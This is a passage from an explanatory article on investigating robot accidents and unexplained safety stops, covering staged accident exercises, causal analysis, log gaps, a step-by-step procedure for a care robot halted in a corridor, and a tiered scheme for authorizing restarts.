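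Limited storage is a weak reason for saving only one image every ten seconds. At 307,200 bytes per image, as in the draft's example, that rate produces about 2.7 gigabytes a day, which fits on a cheap memory card. Ten images a second would produce 265 gigabytes a day. A sensible compromise is to keep the detailed data briefly and save them permanently only when a stop occurs, for example from 30 seconds before it to 30 seconds after.

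### Staged accidents

RoboTIPS, a British research project, tested the recorder by staging accidents with volunteers and having investigators who had not seen the accidents work out what had happened. *Our first mock social robot accident and investigation* (Winfield, 2022) describes the pilot, in which a resident lies injured on a kitchen floor while Pepper, a wheeled humanoid, moves around aimlessly and has not called for help. Five volunteers played the resident, a neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the house manager, and only the resident knew the whole scenario. Two investigators inspected the room and the robot, studied the recorder's data and interviewed all five.

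The investigators correctly deduced the robot's part in the accident, although some of the testimony was unreliable. Two investigators also succeeded in the full exercise in July 2022. In June 2023, others found that a software virus had made a toy robot dog misbehave and distress a child. For ethical reasons, the team staged only the investigation in that exercise. None of these exercises can show how much the recorder contributed, because that would require a second team working from testimony alone.

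*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account. In the simulation, a warehouse worker, "Paul", wears a powered frame that helps his arms lift boxes. He scuffles with a colleague, "Mike", who falls and hurts his back. Paul then goes on working alone, against his manager's advice, and a box falls on his face. The team had planned to simulate a failure by disconnecting the exoskeleton's power, and did so while Paul was not moving a box.

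The recorder saved twelve values a second, covering the muscle signals from both arms, the resulting commands to the elbow motors, and each elbow's position, torque and temperature. But an unplanned fault that day kept it from capturing the muscle signals.

| Question | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | Conflicting testimony; no arm movement in the log; no muscle signals | Perhaps not, with low confidence |
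| Why did the box fall on Paul? | All values in the log fell to zero at that moment | The exoskeleton lost power, with high confidence |
| Why was nobody supervising him? | Testimony | He had not waited for a replacement supervisor |

Even with working muscle sensors, the log might not have settled the first question. A push can last well under a second, so it could fall between two readings.

Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss, but the debriefing showed that they could also mean the recorder had failed. Part of it had in fact failed that day. The team knew the robot had lost power because they had cut it themselves, but investigators of a real accident could not have been so sure. They would have needed a heartbeat in the log, a regular entry meaning "robot powered up and working", which Winfield and colleagues now recommend. Unlike a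 missed heartbeat on Spot, a missing log entry would not stop the robot.

The investigators interviewed the witnesses before reading the log, and later wished they had read the log first so that they could have asked more specific questions. They also warned that a log is persuasive but records only part of what happened. One way to combine the benefits of both orders is to let witnesses describe the event freely, then read the log, and then return to them with specific questions.

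In the exercise's scenario, the exoskeleton also stopped dangerously. It stiffened when it lost power, so Paul could not shield his face and the paramedic could not move his injured arm. The investigators recommended a fail-safe that keeps the exoskeleton from freezing under load.

### Testing whether something was a cause

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, recommend a method called why-because analysis. Investigators put the accident at the top of a graph and work down through its possible causes. They test each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. If it would have, the earlier event was not a cause.

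An example is the fictional accident behind the Pepper exercise. Rose, an elderly woman, falls from a chair, and her robot does not raise the alarm. Its log shows that it kept losing its connection to the hub that links the devices in her home. It had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably did not understand the problem. A cleaner had regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, which almost certainly damaged its sensors. Rose had also forgotten her alarm bracelet, which would not have worked anyway because it relied on the same hub.

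Even with undamaged sensors, the robot could not have sent an alarm, so by a strict test the damage done by the cleaner did not cause the failure. That damage could easily cause the next failure, though, and the fictional investigators sensibly recommend that the cleaner stop using disinfectant on the robot. An investigation should therefore list every safeguard that was not working, including those that made no difference that day.

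Real accidents have rarely looked like this. *AUDITA* (2026) draws on 42 public records of robot accidents, and in every incident with several failures, fixing any one of them would have prevented the accident. But many of these records are American workplace reports going back to 1984, and a care robot whose alarms all depend on one hub may fail differently.

### Witnesses who forget the robot

In *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021), 22 people played Rose's neighbour in an illustrated online version of the accident. They all heard that the robot could not connect to the internet, the most important clue to why it had not raised the alarm. When an interviewer asked about the scene immediately afterwards, several did not mention the robot speaking or moving closer, even when prompted. Witnesses to a real accident may remember the robot better than people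 who saw a drawing, but they would also be more upset and would usually give their account much later.

Witnesses may also describe a robot as if it had feelings. In *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues advise investigators to expect this. If a witness says a robot "panicked", the investigator should ask which parts moved, in what direction and how fast.

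Some robots can explain their actions in words. Salvini and colleagues warn against taking these explanations at face value, because an explanation generated after the event may not match the process that led to the action. An investigator can treat the explanation as a lead and check it against the log.

### Newer work on records

A log can also look complete even when new data has stopped arriving. *A Practical Proprioceptive Data Collection Utility for the Unitree GO1* (2026) examines 51 recordings from a four-legged robot. About 90 per cent of the rows repeated the previous one. No new data on the robot's state arrived for 10.5 seconds in one recording and 49.4 seconds in another. The recordings cannot show whether the network lost messages or whether the robot or the logging computer stalled.

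Numbering the robot's messages would help explain gaps in the log. If the numbers jump after a gap, the robot kept sending and the messages were lost on the way or in the logger. If the numbers continue without a jump, the robot stopped sending.

*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends recording a humanoid's sensor data, posture, control variables and current behaviour, and using software to move back and forth through the recording and see the robot in three dimensions. The exoskeleton investigators had asked for something similar because they found the raw data hard to interpret.

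Lack of access can hinder an investigation as much as missing data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that outside investigators often depend on an AI provider's voluntary cooperation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and operators keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and make them available to investigators.

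Buyers can ask for such access in advance. Winfield was the first author of IEEE 7001-2021, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. The standard defines levels of transparency for different groups, including accident investigators, so a purchase contract can require a specific level.

### Eleven steps for a robot that stops in a corridor

Suppose a wheeled care robot carrying drinks stops in a corridor at 3 p.m., though nobody has pressed a button and nothing seems to be in its way. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives a general order for responding to incidents: stabilize the situation, preserve the evidence, find the causes, correct them, and validate the correction before the robot returns to service. The steps below apply that order to this case. Retesting the stop, naming the person who authorizes the restart, running slowly at first, and checking sister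 robots are proposals based on the earlier cases, not part of an established procedure.

1. Make the scene safe. A halted robot can still hurt someone. In a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents, cited by Winfield and colleagues, only about a fifth happened during undisturbed automatic operation, and many were associated with troubleshooting. A carer keeps residents away, removes the drinks and presses the emergency stop, which on this robot cuts motor power but leaves the computer on. A humanoid would need support first.

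2. Save the logs before switching anything off. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* recommends an order of volatility, which means collecting the evidence that will disappear soonest first. A technician photographs the screen and copies the log, the active faults, the software version and the stop settings. Restarting the robot could erase some of these, as it can on Spot when a service registers again.

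3. Identify the trigger. The log shows a protective stop ordered by the front lidar at 15:02. The Wi-Fi was connected and the battery was half full. If the log had ended without any stop order, the technician would have examined the power supply and the recorder next.

4. Decide whether the stop was justified, false or late. The last camera image shows an empty corridor, but it is four seconds older than the stop, so someone could have stepped in front of the robot in between. A resident says the robot "was scared of the sun". Asked what it did, she says that it slowed twice while facing a bright window and then stopped. Gupta and colleagues note that a sensor can work properly and still deliver invalid data, for example after a splash of water. The technician provisionally classes the stop as false.

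5. Reproduce the fault under restraint or in simulation. At 3 p.m. the next day, the technician disconnects the drive motors and pushes the robot along the corridor with its sensors on. The lidar orders a stop in six of ten passes. The technician finds a film of disinfectant on the lidar's window and wipes it off, and the next ten passes produce no stop. If the film had made no difference, this would happen only about once in 10,000 tries. To rule out a change in the sunlight, the technician applies the disinfectant again and the stops return.

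6. Look for damage from the stop itself. Agilent's *Recovering from an emergency stop*, instructions for a laboratory robot, tells users to remove anything the robot may have dropped. Here the abrupt halt has spilled juice into a connector, which could have caused a second, unrelated fault a few days later.

7. Repair the cause. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against assigning responsibility solely to the component where the error became visible. The lidar did nothing wrong, and the cleaner was following the hygiene rules. The home therefore switches to a cleaning product that leaves no film, and asks the manufacturer for a warning when the window is dirty. The technician also replaces the connector.

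8. Retest the stop function. Someone has to check that nobody has made the lidar less sensitive to end the false stops. The technician rolls a dummy leg into the robot's path in bright and dim light, presses each stop button, and interrupts the radio link. After each emergency stop, the technician also confirms that the robot stays halted until someone resets it.

9. Have a named person authorize the restart. Airlines commonly keep their safety teams separate from operations, so that pressure to keep working does not influence them. In a small care home the safety officer can fill this role, but the shift leader who is waiting for the drinks should not. The officer signs a record of the trigger, the cause, the tests and any remaining doubts.

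10. Run the robot slowly, with someone watching. Halving its speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter. The trial should last until the robot has passed the window on several sunny afternoons, because a week of cloudy weather would prove nothing about this fault.

11. Check sister robots. The home has three more robots of the same model, and the same cleaner wipes them. The technician inspects their lidar windows and searches their logs for similar stops. After a late or missed stop, this check should come immediately after the logs have been saved, since the other robots may be about to fail in the same way.

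### When the technician finds no fault

The corridor test could also have produced no stops. The technician might then report "no fault found", a phrase maintenance staff use when they cannot reproduce a reported problem. The fault may still exist, because a loose contact may open only when warm, and a radio link may fail only when the corridor is full of visitors.

Suppose a fault appears on average once in 200 hours of operation. A two-hour test has about a 1 per cent chance of catching it. If the technician put the chance of such a fault at 50 per cent before the test, a clean result should lower that estimate only to about 49.7 per cent. A test would have to run for about 600 hours, or 25 continuous days, to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the fault at least once.

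Few operators can wait that long, and some stops have a harmless cause that leaves no trace. Whether the robot can return should therefore depend on what it did. If it stopped properly and put nobody at risk, it can work again under conditions such as low speed, more detailed logging and routes away from stairs. The unexplained stop stays in its record so that the next technician knows about it if another occurs.

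A robot that moved unexpectedly or failed to stop could injure someone if it does so again. It should stay out of service until a technician has found the cause, or has at least replaced every part that could plausibly be responsible and retested the stop. Just restarting the robot does neither, and may erase evidence needed to explain the next failure.

### When no single part is broken

The technician in the corridor could wipe off the cause. If a neural network had ordered the stop, the log might have shown only that a danger score crossed its threshold, while the camera, computer and motors all worked properly. The error could have been in the training data, or in the combined effect of millions of numbers inside the network.

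*An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) sorted the bugs it examined into 18 causes. Eight were specific to AI-controlled robots, and most of those involved the AI's reasoning and decisions. But an investigator should not blame the network too quickly. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) recommends recording whether a failure arose in planning, in the data connection, in transferring a skill from one kind of body to another, or in physical execution. For example, if a gripper slips after the model correctly predicts how an object should move, the main failure is in execution, and retraining the planner may not help.

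*From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026) proposes a method for finding which internal components of a robot's network caused a particular failure. Existing tools can show which concepts a network represents, but not which components caused the failure. The method replays the incident in a simulator and works out what would have happened if a component had behaved differently, much like the test in why-because analysis. If it works, engineers could repair only the responsible components instead of retraining the whole model, which is expensive and may leave the fault in place.

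The method assumes a simulator can replay the incident exactly. To come close, investigators need the same version of the network, the same sensor data and any random numbers the network used, so the recorder has to save all of these. Even then, a simulator may not reproduce sunlight on a polished floor or the way a person stumbles.

Until such methods are reliable, it is more practical to find the conditions in which the network fails than the part of it that is at fault. The technician can vary the light, the floor and the position of the dummy, then keep the robot away from the conditions that cause failures. After retraining, the developer should repeat all the earlier stop tests, because the new version may fail in situations the old one handled well. Every robot that runs the same network shares the flaw, however new or well maintained it is, so a dangerous failure in one is a reason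 to suspect them all.

### Three seconds, thirty seconds or the whole run again

Manufacturers' instructions often focus on getting the robot working again. Flexiv's *Error Handling*, a page for programmers of its robot arms, distinguishes minor faults, such as an unreasonable command, from critical ones, in which the arm exceeds a safety limit. A critical fault cuts the power and applies the brakes. The same software command clears both kinds, in less than 3 seconds for a minor fault and about 30 seconds for a critical one. A programmer could therefore write a program that clears every fault automatically, including those a person should investigate.

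If a joint on a Flexiv arm has moved beyond its permitted range, the arm enters a recovery state after the reset, and the user has to bring the joint back before normal operation can resume. A ready-made program can do this automatically, but the arm may then move before anyone has found out why the joint went too far. The programmer should first save the messages stored by Flexiv's software, especially on older models, which need a full power cycle to clear a critical fault.

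Agilent is stricter about interrupted work. After an emergency stop, the user has to empty the gripper, clear away the labware, restart the software and repeat the run from the beginning. This makes sense in a laboratory, where a half-finished experiment may be worthless. But a user who would lose a day's work may hesitate to press the button. The instructions for restoring the robot also include no step for finding out why someone pressed it.

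Before a care robot restarts or resumes an interrupted medicine round, a person has to check what it has already delivered. Repeating the work is not always safer than resuming it, because starting the round again could give some residents a second dose, while resuming at the wrong point could leave someone out.

### Matching the diagnosis to the danger

Going through all eleven steps after every stop would be impractical. If a fleet of robots stops ten times a day and a full diagnosis takes two hours, diagnosing every stop would take 20 hours of work a day, and the staff would soon look for ways around it. If nine of those stops have an obvious, harmless cause and need only a two-minute check, the total falls to 2 hours and 18 minutes. The proposed levels below are for deciding which stops need more than a quick check.

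| Level | What happened | Before restart | Who authorizes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Justified stop with a known cause and no damage, such as a resident stepping in front of the robot | Check the scene and the load; the log saves automatically | Trained person on the spot |
| 2 | False or unexplained stop that put nobody at risk | Full diagnosis; conditional return if no cause is found | Named technician or safety officer |
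| 3 | Late or missed stop, unexpected movement, fall or near miss | Full diagnosis; robot stays out of service and sister robots are checked at once | Safety officer independent of operations |
| 4 | Serious injury, or a dangerous fault that the whole fleet may share | Sister robots stop too; outside investigators examine the evidence | Senior manager outside the operating team, after the outside review |

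Anyone should be able to raise the level, but only the person who authorizes restarts at the higher level should be able to lower it. Otherwise, busy staff could class a near miss as a harmless stop. The corridor stop begins at level 2 because nobody knows its cause. It would move to level 3 if the log showed that a resident had been in front of the robot for two seconds before the lidar reacted.

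Repeated stops should also raise the level, even if each one seems harmless. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording unexpected stops and repeated retries because they can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. A simple rule would be to treat the third level 1 stop in the same place within a week as level 2. Even if staff know why the robot stopped each time, someone still has to find out why it keeps stopping there.
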